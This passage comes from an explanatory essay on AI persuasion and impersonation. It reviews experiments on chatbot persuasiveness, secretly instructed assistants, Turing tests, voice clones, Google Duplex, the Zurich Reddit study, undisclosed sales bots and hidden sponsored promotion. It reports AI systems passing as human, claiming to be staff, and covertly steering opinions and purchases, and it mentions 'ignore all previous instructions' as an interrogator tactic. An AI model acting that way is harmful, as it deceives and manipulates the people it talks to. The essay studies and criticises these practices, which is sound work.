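| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came largely from speed and length. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A voice agent or robot has to speak slowly enough for people to follow, so it may lose much of this advantage, though the experiments covered only text.

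Political campaigns mostly use advertisements, so ads are a more relevant comparison for them than champion debaters. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that two Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 were about as persuasive as campaign videos. Newer models did better. In the 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a video raised it by 13 or 14.

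Opinions of presidential candidates seem harder to shift. Before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). The researchers instructed it to be respectful and to rely on facts, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. Science in Poland reports that these effects are about four times those of advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In Canada, the effect was nearly three times as large as in the United States, and it fell by more than half when the researchers kept the model from using facts.

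Chen, Kalla and Le point out that the figures for advertisements came from earlier studies with different participants. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the voters also knew the AI would try to persuade them. They may therefore have been more guarded than unsuspecting users, or more willing to play along.

### How long the effects last

The best-known early evidence of lasting change concerns conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that conversations with GPT-4 made people less confident in theories such as the faked moon landings, and that they were still less confident two months later. Several other trials have since found similar reductions. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which AI also persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

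Effects on policy opinions fade faster. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversation, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A single conversation in spring would therefore have little influence on an autumn election, though a chatbot that people use every day could repeat its arguments.

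### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom talk to an AI about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, give their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

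The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16 points. The most effective strategy raised it by 24 points and let the model combine all the others, including appeals to emotion and helping people plan when and how they would act. The chatbot changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but got its additional signatures mainly from people who already did. Much of its influence on behaviour therefore came from getting sympathetic people to act.

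AI can also raise money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity raised it by 7 pence. The effect didn't carry over to a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Donating part of a £1 bonus is also a small sacrifice, and people may give away an unexpected pound more readily than their own savings.

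### Does it work outside paid experiments?

Nearly all participants in these studies were paid to have the conversation. Sceptics argue that most people would never spend ten minutes discussing tax policy with a chatbot, so even a very persuasive one would have little influence.

In 2025, Chen, Kalla and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. When they offered people a dollar to take part, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertisements, but that it would be hard to reach many people this way.

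Their estimate favors the chatbot. It assumes that the chatbot would work as well on the public as on paid participants, while video advertisements would keep only 1% of their effect, the lowest guess among 12 experts. With the experts' median guess of 14%, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the most realistic test so far. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant and paid people to use it regularly, but let them choose what to talk about. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into groups. For one group, they secretly added an instruction to the system prompt telling the assistant to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.

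After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), a small but statistically significant effect. When the researchers treated one question as a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the assistant had persuaded only about one more person in a hundred, a difference that could have been due to chance. Among other users, a single open conversation about basic income had about ten times the effect and persuaded 21 people in a hundred.

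The assistant had few openings to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in the group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But rarity explains only part of the result, because even among users who received the argument, the estimated effect was about a fifth of that of the open conversation. A passing remark in a discussion of household budgets is much weaker than a sustained argument. Susser and colleagues treat hidden influence as the essence of manipulation, but here the need to stay hidden made the chatbot far less persuasive.

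The assistant's influence wasn't entirely hidden, either. Users in this group were slightly more likely to find the assistant biased and slightly less willing to recommend it. The perceived bias could weaken its influence further. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased.

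There are several replies to the sceptics. Participants in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could leave with their full fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, so they evidently didn't find the conversation a chore. Velez and colleagues deliberately used a restrained hidden instruction and didn't train the model to persuade. They also note that even a very small effect could matter in a close election.

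The strongest evidence against this comes from another part of the same study. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the assistant, and secretly told it to present social media favourably to some of them. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income, and more than half of the change remained three weeks later. A hidden instruction seems to work much better when the conversation is already about its subject. Political campaigns rarely have that advantage, but a mattress retailer's chatbot discusses mattresses with almost every customer.

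### How developers test for persuasion

A developer can test a model's persuasiveness by asking people how convincing its messages are or by measuring whether the messages change anyone's mind. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on the first method in 2024. In the system card for its o1 model, which describes the model and its safety tests, OpenAI rated persuasion a "medium" risk largely on the basis of how convincing people found its messages. People's impressions of a message are rarely a good guide to how much it changes opinions, so such a rating could be much too high or too low.

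Anthropic's tests from the same year did measure people's opinions before and after they read an argument. Chen and colleagues thought this was better but had doubts about the design, because the group that read human arguments included many more repeat participants and Anthropic compared human and AI arguments on different claims. The effect of reading one argument is also weak evidence of how persuasive a conversation would be. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

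Developers can also train models to refuse persuasion tasks, but commercial models rarely refuse ordinary political ones. In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI never refused to persuade. The second had one reported refusal, in which a Claude model discussed both sides instead. The experiments used mainstream arguments about wages and tuition, so the results don't show how the models would respond to a request to spread a dangerous falsehood.

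A test for manipulation would have to measure more than changed opinions. The quiz by Liu and colleagues, for example, counts how often a model persuades people to accept a wrong answer when doing so would lose them money. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers become more political. They also want developers to measure how often persuasive content reaches users. Anthropic has published some figures that help with this, reporting that in one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

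Even a thorough test of a model wouldn't cover everything that deployers do with it. The assistant that argued about basic income ran on commercially available models, and the researchers made it persuade people by changing the system prompt. A developer would have to test its model with similar system prompts, and an auditor would have to test each deployer's chatbot separately.

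## Machines that pass as human

The American voters who discussed Trump and Harris with a chatbot knew it was a machine. In many other conversations people can't tell, and whoever runs the machine may prefer that they don't know.

Suppose a woman telephones a hotel and mistakes its voice agent for a receptionist, because the voice is good and she is thinking about her booking. Nobody has necessarily done anything wrong yet. If she asks how long it has worked there and it changes the subject to breakfast times, it has failed to correct her mistake. If it says it started in March, it has claimed to be human. Only the second reply is a lie, but the hotel is responsible for the evasion too if it could have foreseen the question.

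It also matters what sort of human the machine pretends to be. An invented person, such as Maya when the mattress retailer passes her off as a real saleswoman, draws on the goodwill people show any stranger. A machine that poses as a particular person, such as the customer's sister, uses trust that the sister earned, so it wrongs her as well as the customer. One that poses as a nurse or a lawyer uses people's trust in training and licences. This last deception doesn't require passing as human, since a chatbot can admit that it is software and still claim a psychologist's licence.

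### Turing tests

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machines by whether they could pass as human in a typed conversation. Jones and Bergen ran the standard form of this test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, first circulated in 2025). An interrogator exchanges messages with two "witnesses" at once, one human and one machine, on a split screen. Both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator has to decide which one is.

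The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, who played 1,023 games. Some models received only brief background about the game and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a later study with 205 online participants, games lasted 15 minutes. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

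| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online participants, 5 minutes | Online participants, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |

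News reports usually give GPT-4.5's combined figure of 73%, which means that interrogators comparing the model with a real person judged the model to be the human almost three times in four. It doesn't measure the share of people who would take the model for human if they met it alone. The model could beat real people because interrogators compared both witnesses with their own idea of a human, and only the model had been told to act like an introvert who uses slang.

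Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic, but only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half. The reason they gave most often for their choice was the witness's writing style. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies, probably because models have learned from a great deal of writing about subjects like love and weather. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, though the people who tried this may have been more skilful players. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently helped. Some people judged ELIZA, a 1960s program, to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

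These interrogators knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine and were trying to identify it. A person answering a message at work has no such warning, so a machine can probably pass more easily in a short exchange like that than it did in the test. The test is weaker evidence about deceptions that have to last for weeks.

Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models may be worse at working out how to seem human than at doing it. A newer model seems able to do both. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a Turing test in Finnish and asked ChatGPT 5.2 itself to write the persona prompt. The prompt described a young Finn who types quickly on a phone, forgets details, avoids lists and, if asked, answers "naturally" that they are human.

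The researchers had predicted that the model would fail, partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs so much from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. Colloquial Finnish misled the judges, who cited it as a sign of a human in 23 of their interim assessments and were right in only two. The sample is small, and the researchers helped the model by telling it to match the length of the human's answers, but these judges had no reliable way of spotting the machine.

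Impersonating a particular person to their friends is harder to test. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a chatbot from one researcher's last ten years of messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with both the researcher and the chatbot in 20 rounds, and picked the chatbot as the real researcher in seven. In ten other rounds, the chatbot competed against a friend who was also imitating the researcher, and it won seven. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The game also set a topic to prevent the questions a suspicious friend would ask, such as what the friend had given the researcher for a birthday.

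### Cloned and synthetic voices

Machines have passed as human less often in spoken conversation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking to nine voice systems and had 397 players of an online game judge whether the other speaker was human. The players judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 87% for real people in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems followed the conversation nearly as well as people did, but their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words, and they rarely hesitated or breathed. The judgements were made before mid-September 2025, and current voice agents may well do better.

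A voice that only has to read out prepared words is much more convincing, especially if it is a clone, which software makes from recordings of a real person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 voices with a commercial service. Listeners who heard a clone and the real speaker judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. Other listeners, who had to judge whether single clips were real or AI-generated, correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. Most clips lasted a few seconds, and longer ones were easier to judge.

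*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reports a lower figure from a larger study, with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners judged a clone and its source to be the same person in 59% of responses. They judged two genuine recordings of one speaker to be the same person only 69% of the time, so the clones came fairly close to genuine recordings. People are poor at matching voices they don't know well, which makes impersonation easier.

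Clones may also sound more human than synthetic voices that aren't modelled on a particular person. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human, a difference that could have been due to chance. In another experiment, listeners labelled only 41% of the generic synthetic voices as human. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from every recording, so listeners had fewer cues that the real voices were human.

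Hesitations are poor evidence that a voice is human. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, wrote "uh" and "um" into the scripts of imaginary scam calls and had both people and generic AI voices read them. Listeners were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing, though there were only 22 of them. Brief practice may not help either. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake voices but did not make them better at telling fake voices from real ones.

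In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in a cloned version of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The call was a recording, so the fake voice didn't have to answer questions. Barrington and colleagues recount that Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, made it for $150 with a cloning service that cost as little as $5 a month. Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, received a $6 million fine and faced charges that included impersonating a candidate. The company that transmitted the calls received a $1 million fine.

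### Google Duplex

On 8 May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recorded telephone calls to an audience of developers. In one, the company's new Duplex system booked an appointment at a hair salon, and in the other it called a restaurant about a table. Duplex was meant to make such calls for users of Google's digital assistant. The staff who answered "evidently didn't realize" they were talking to software, according to Inquirer Technology's *Human-sounding Google Assistant sparks ethics questions* (2018).

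The audience cheered, but the reaction elsewhere was much less friendly. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called it "horrifying" that the assistant pretended to be human and added "ummm" and "aaah" to deceive the person on the line (quoted in Fortune, 2018). Two days after the demonstration, Google said it was designing the feature "with disclosure built-in". It is unclear whether that had always been the plan. Bloomberg News' *Google grapples with 'horrifying' reaction to Duplex AI experiment* (2018) reported that the product was unfinished and that Google hadn't yet agreed on how to make the disclosure.

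Duplex doesn't claim to be a person in any of these reports. The argument was about its "ums", which Google's engineers explained as sounds people often make "when they are gathering their thoughts". If the software needed a moment, a short tone would have given fair notice of the delay, as an "um" does, without suggesting a person at the other end. By designing Duplex to say "um", Google made people more likely to mistake it for a person, which goes further than failing to correct that mistake.

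The errand itself was harmless. The salon got a booking from a real customer, and the receptionist lost nothing that she would have noticed.

### The Reddit experiment

People on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments there without telling the members or the volunteer moderators. They wanted to find out whether a language model could change people's views in a real discussion.

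The team created 34 accounts. Reddit's spam filters shadowbanned 21 of them, hiding their posts without telling the account holder, according to Administrata. That leaves 13, which is the number the researchers disclosed, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* counted more than a thousand comments. The accounts posed as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

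According to *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, researchers read the comments before posting them "to ensure no harmful or unethical content was published". They evidently didn't consider an invented history of sexual assault harmful or unethical.

PC Gamer reported that the AI's comments were three to six times more persuasive than people's. The team decided not to publish its results, so the figure never went through peer review. Even if it is right, it doesn't show that the false identities made the comments more persuasive, because the experiment had no labelled AI comments for comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can be more persuasive than ordinary people without inventing a life story.

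The researchers revealed the experiment themselves in a message to the moderators. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that they apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify "disobeying the rules". The moderators told the members on 26 April 2025, calling the experiment "psychological manipulation". They objected to the experiment rather than to research as such, and pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the forum without experimenting on anyone. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quotes their statement that people "do not come here to discuss their views with AI".

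Reddit banned the accounts and considered legal action. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that Ben Lee, the company's top lawyer, called the experiment "deeply wrong", both morally and legally. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study, although the principal investigator had received a warning. The university then said it would investigate and review how it assesses such projects. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, written for an association of technology researchers, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias called the experiment plainly unethical.

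The Zurich team's best defence is that laboratory studies can't show what covert AI does in everyday settings, and that others will use it without admitting it. But Velez and colleagues later studied hidden persuasion in people who had agreed to use an AI assistant and knew that it was one. The Zurich team couldn't have measured the effect of a false human identity this way, but they would still have learned a good deal without telling strangers about an invented assault.

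### Is impersonation wrong if nobody is harmed?

Suppose a forum member spent an hour writing a kind and careful answer to the assault survivor, never found out the truth, and felt rather good about what she had done. It is hard to say that she was harmed, but most people would think she had grounds for complaint.

One explanation is that she lost the chance to consent. She had agreed to argue with other people, and she might have declined to tell a machine about her life or let it try to change her opinions. People often talk to strangers online without knowing their age or employer, but this forum had a rule against undisclosed AI, so the researchers knew its members cared whether they were talking to a machine. Where there is no rule, a deployer's own expectations are good evidence that people care, as when a company doesn't disclose its AI because it thinks they would hang up.

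She also gave her care to something that couldn't return it or benefit from it. Reading a stranger's account of an assault and answering it properly is tiring, and she could have given that hour to somebody who needed it. A human liar would have wasted her sympathy too, but software can tell the same story to thousands of people in an evening. The argument assumes that the machine has no feelings to comfort, which Danaher would want to leave open, but the assault certainly never happened.

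The third argument concerns everyone else. In an essay for The Atlantic in 2023, the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared machines that pass as people to counterfeit money. A forged banknote may never hurt the shopkeeper who takes it and passes it on, but once there are enough of them, nobody can trust a real one. Dennett called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", in a passage that Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reproduces, and thought they could destroy human freedom as well as economies. Splice Today's *I Am the Most Dangerous Artifact in Human History* (2024), by an opponent of his, quotes the political part of the argument, which is that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. He wanted a total ban, with penalties as severe as morality allows short of death, according to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten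 the Cognitive Elite?*

There is some evidence that fakes lower trust in real voices. Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 human recordings in two experiments with different listeners. Listeners labelled 81% of the human recordings as human when the other voices were generic synthetic ones, but only 62% when the other voices were more convincing clones. Half the voices in this laboratory task were fake, which is unlike ordinary life, but a mother who rings her son from a borrowed phone could meet the same doubt.

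This supports the comparison with money better than it supports Dennett's conclusions. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls the essay alarmist. A listening test about rainbows is no evidence that civilisation is in danger. A ban on creating such machines is also too broad, because the damage comes from passing them off as people. Toy banknotes don't weaken a currency, because nobody tries to spend them, and a chatbot that plays Napoleon for a history class doesn't make anyone doubt whether their callers are human.

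### Role-play, errands and people who would rather not know

**Role-play** is not subject to any of the three arguments when the user knows it is role-play. A user who asks a chatbot to be a ship's captain has agreed to hear it say that it is a fifty-year-old man. The participants in Jones and Bergen's games also agreed to be fooled. But if a user loses track of the game, as a child or a very lonely person might, or asks in earnest whether anyone is there, the chatbot's answer is no longer part of a fiction the user has agreed to.

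**Harmless errands** make it harder to say why a machine shouldn't pass as human. The salon receptionist would presumably have given Duplex the same appointment if she had known it was a machine, so the objection that she didn't consent is weak. Her courtesy wasn't wasted either, since a real customer got the haircut. The remaining concern is the effect on trust, which is tiny for one call but not for millions. That seems enough reason to require an announcement, which takes only a few seconds. If receptionists then hung up, it would inconvenience Google, but it would also show that they cared whether the caller was human.

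People who have lost their speech can make calls with a synthetic clone of their own voice. These calls aren't impersonation, because a person is on the line choosing the words. A rule that every call in an artificial voice must be announced as coming from a machine would make these callers say something false.

Some deceptions of this kind also seem justified. Lavan and colleagues mention Daisy, a voice agent that the telephone company O2 built to keep scammers talking. Daisy deceives a scammer about everything that the forum member was deceived about, but he has little ground for complaint, because he was trying to rob the person he thought he was talking to. Impersonation, like other kinds of lying, can therefore be wrong in general without being wrong in every case.

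Finally, some people would rather not know whether they are talking to a machine. A man who plays chess online may enjoy thinking that his talkative opponent could be human, and being told otherwise would spoil that. He can waive his own claim to be told, but not other players' claims, and his choice is meaningful only if he knows that his opponent might be a machine. A chess site could ask him for his preference when he signs up, but a voice agent that calls a stranger can't ask whether he wants to know without revealing that it is a machine.

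## Undisclosed machines and hidden promotion in sales

If the mattress retailer puts Maya on the telephone, it can hide from a customer either that she is a machine or that she is selling mattresses. It can let him think she is a human saleswoman, or it can admit that she is software but present her as an impartial adviser on sleep.

The retailer can tell the customer that Maya is a machine (identity disclosure) without telling him what it has instructed her to get him to do, and for whom (intent disclosure). It has to disclose both to end both kinds of concealment.

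### Sales calls from machines

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known field experiment on undisclosed machines in sales. It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive highly structured sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. The seller was a financial services company (Low, 2019). Some bots never said they were machines, while others said so at the start, after the conversation, or only after the customer had bought something.

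Undisclosed bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Together, these results imply that a disclosed bot sold slightly less than an inexperienced worker, so a company that replaced such workers with bots would lose the whole gain in sales by disclosing them. Luo's university publicised the study under the title *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don’t reveal it’s a chatbot*.

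Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a prejudice against machines, since the same bot did well when customers didn't know what it was. Hang-ups alone don't explain the result. Disclosure had a weaker effect when it came late and among customers who had used AI before.

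Prejudice may not be the whole explanation. Aharoni and Fridlund found that people work harder to please an interviewer they believe to be human, and many of us stay on the line with a salesman because it feels rude to cut him off. Some of the undisclosed bot's sales may have come from that courtesy, in which case the bot seemed more competent than it was because customers thought the caller was human.

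A later experiment found a much smaller negative effect from disclosure. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. The platform's voice agent telephoned 11,000 drivers to offer them work, and began some of the calls by introducing itself as "an AI customer service". This lowered a driver's chance of responding by about 11 percentage points. But it made no reliable difference to the length of the calls or to the drivers' willingness to take the load, according to the paper's online appendix.

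The figures of 80% and 11 points aren't directly comparable because the two experiments measured different things. The drivers were also hearing about paid work rather than being asked to spend money, and a person would call them later to agree the price. Neither study provides much evidence about today's voice agents. The freight study appeared in 2026, but the calls date from 2022 or earlier.

Xu and colleagues also tested speech habits like the "ums" for which Google Duplex was criticized. Some versions of the agent used interjections such as "well" and "mm-hmm", or fillers such as "that, uh". Fillers alone raised drivers' willingness to take the load by about 20 points. The fairest test of disclosure is between two versions that both used interjections and fillers. The response rate was about five or six points lower for the version that disclosed it was a machine, but at least as many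 drivers were willing to take the load. That version also did no worse than the original agent, which neither disclosed nor said "um". The platform adopted the humanlike features after the experiment.

Xu and colleagues think the fillers increased trust, and they found that drivers told the humanlike versions more about themselves. This benefits the platform, but a driver's trust may be misplaced if a hesitation makes him forget what he heard ten seconds earlier.

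Humanlike features can also have drawbacks for the company using them. *Estimating the Impact of “Humanizing” Customer Service Chatbots* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2021) reports an experiment with a chatbot that bought used clothes for an American retailer. Humour, pauses before replies and signs of social presence led more people to complete the transaction, but also made them more sensitive to the price. The researchers suggest that people start to judge fairness, or to haggle, when a machine seems more like a person.

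### Machines that pose as staff

YunYou's agent came close to saying that it was human. In one call that Xu and colleagues transcribed, a driver asks who is calling, and the agent, which does not disclose that it is a machine, answers, "I am the dispatcher of Yunyou Logistics." Later it offers to have the dispatcher call him about the price.

The agent used the same line with drivers who had only said hello, so it seems to have been part of the script, not an answer prepared for suspicious drivers. None of the transcribed drivers asks whether the caller is a person. Still, "dispatcher" is a job that people hold, so the line suggests a human caller, which goes beyond failing to correct the driver's mistake.

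The version that disclosed it was an AI also used the line, so it introduced itself as an AI and, one sentence later, as the dispatcher. A driver who noticed the contradiction might have concluded that the AI had transferred him to a person. The experiment may therefore understate the effect of a clear disclosure.

A scripted agent can claim to be human only if somebody writes the claim in advance. A language model needs only one general instruction to do so, as in the Finnish Turing test. Some developers' models may refuse such an instruction, but a seller can choose another.

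Many companies use a chatbot for routine questions and have employees take over the difficult ones in the same chat window, so it can also be hard to state accurately whether a customer is talking to a machine or a person. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023), in *More Than a Bot?*, found that customers who knew about the employees wrote as they would to a person, because they wanted to make a good impression. The chatbot could then handle fewer of their requests, which left more work for the staff, so a company can have a reason to conceal its employees' involvement as well as the chatbot's.

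### Does disclosure harm customers?

Luo's results suggest an argument against making sellers disclose their bots. The bot sells as well as a good employee and costs less, but customers who learn that it is a machine turn it down out of prejudice and miss a service they would otherwise have accepted. A disclosure rule would then hurt the people it is meant to protect.

A bot that sells as many financial products as a proficient worker is plainly good for the company. Its value to customers depends on whether they needed the products, which a count of purchases doesn't measure. Some customers who were curt with the disclosed bot may have avoided a bad purchase.

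The company also keeps the savings from using a chatbot, unless it cuts its prices. Gnewuch and colleagues summarise research by Castelo and others in which people rated a service lower when they knew it came from a chatbot, because they assumed, probably correctly, that the company was trying to save money.

Even if customers are prejudiced against bots and would be better off dealing with one, that doesn't justify deceiving them. A baker whose customers refuse margarine, although they can't taste the difference, may offer them a free slice or charge less for the cake, but he shouldn't tell them it is butter. Whatever telemarketing rules require, a company with a good bot has the same honest options. A discount for customers who deal with the bot would also show that they share in the saving.

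Disclosure didn't measurably reduce the number of truck drivers willing to take a load, and a better voice made up for most of the responses it lost. This suggests improving the disclosed agent, even though the argument for not disclosing should be strongest for these drivers, who may lose a paid job if they ignore the call.

Concealment also has drawbacks for customers. Gnewuch and colleagues cite research by Castillo and others in which people felt fooled when they discovered that what seemed to be a human was a chatbot. They also cite a study by Grimes and others in which disclosure lowered people's expectations, which made the chatbot more likely to exceed them.

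Luo and colleagues recommend late disclosure as a compromise. Disclosure after the purchase is nearly useless to the customer because he has already decided. Disclosure between the conversation and the purchase is better because he can still back out, but by then he has spent his time and perhaps told a machine about his finances. The case for delay would be stronger if the call served only the customer, as when a bank's voice agent warns him that someone is emptying his account, but most sales calls also serve the seller.

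### An adviser with something to sell

Two of the researchers behind the GPT-4 debates have since studied hidden promotion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books were each asked to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly designated as sponsored a random fifth of the books each person saw, so someone unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

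One group used an ordinary search page that put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other groups chatted with one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model searched the catalogue, and each search returned five books, one of them sponsored. In the mildest version, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the others, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these versions included a warning about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books "Sponsored". In another, the researchers told the model to hide what it was doing.

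Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
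| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with persuasion, intent hidden | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The search result doesn't differ reliably from chance, and placing books first in a chat did not work significantly better than placing them first in a search. So talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Most of the effect came from the instruction to persuade, which raised the share to three times that expected by chance. The five models didn't differ significantly in how well they persuaded.

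This effect is far larger than the one Velez and colleagues found for hidden arguments about basic income. A shopping assistant doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring up a product, and it is easier to change which novel someone picks than what they think of the welfare state.

The effect of the labels is harder to determine. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance or could understate the effect, because the data are compatible with anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise. The labelled group also took part about three weeks after the unlabelled one. The experiment does show that most people chose a sponsored book despite a warning and a label, at least where the promotion was part of the advice. The model sometimes used the label to promote the book by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

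The group that saw the "Sponsored" labels had a detection score of only 35.1%, possibly because the question asked about bias, and someone may see an open advertisement without calling it biased. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but did not connect them to the chatbot's apparently helpful opinions.

### Why hiding the intent weakened the sales talk

When Salvi and colleagues told the model to hide its intent, it sold less and fewer people noticed the promotion. To see why, they compared how the chatbots described sponsored and unsponsored books in the same conversation.

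The openly persuasive version almost always praised the sponsored book in superlatives. It tied that book to the reader's tastes far more often than it did the others (a gap of 65 percentage points). It also often made claims about the book's reception that the catalogue did not support, though demonstrably false claims were rare. It attached caveats to the other books much more often than to the sponsored one (a gap of 55 points), and more often gave them a flat description with no reason to read them (42 points). Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

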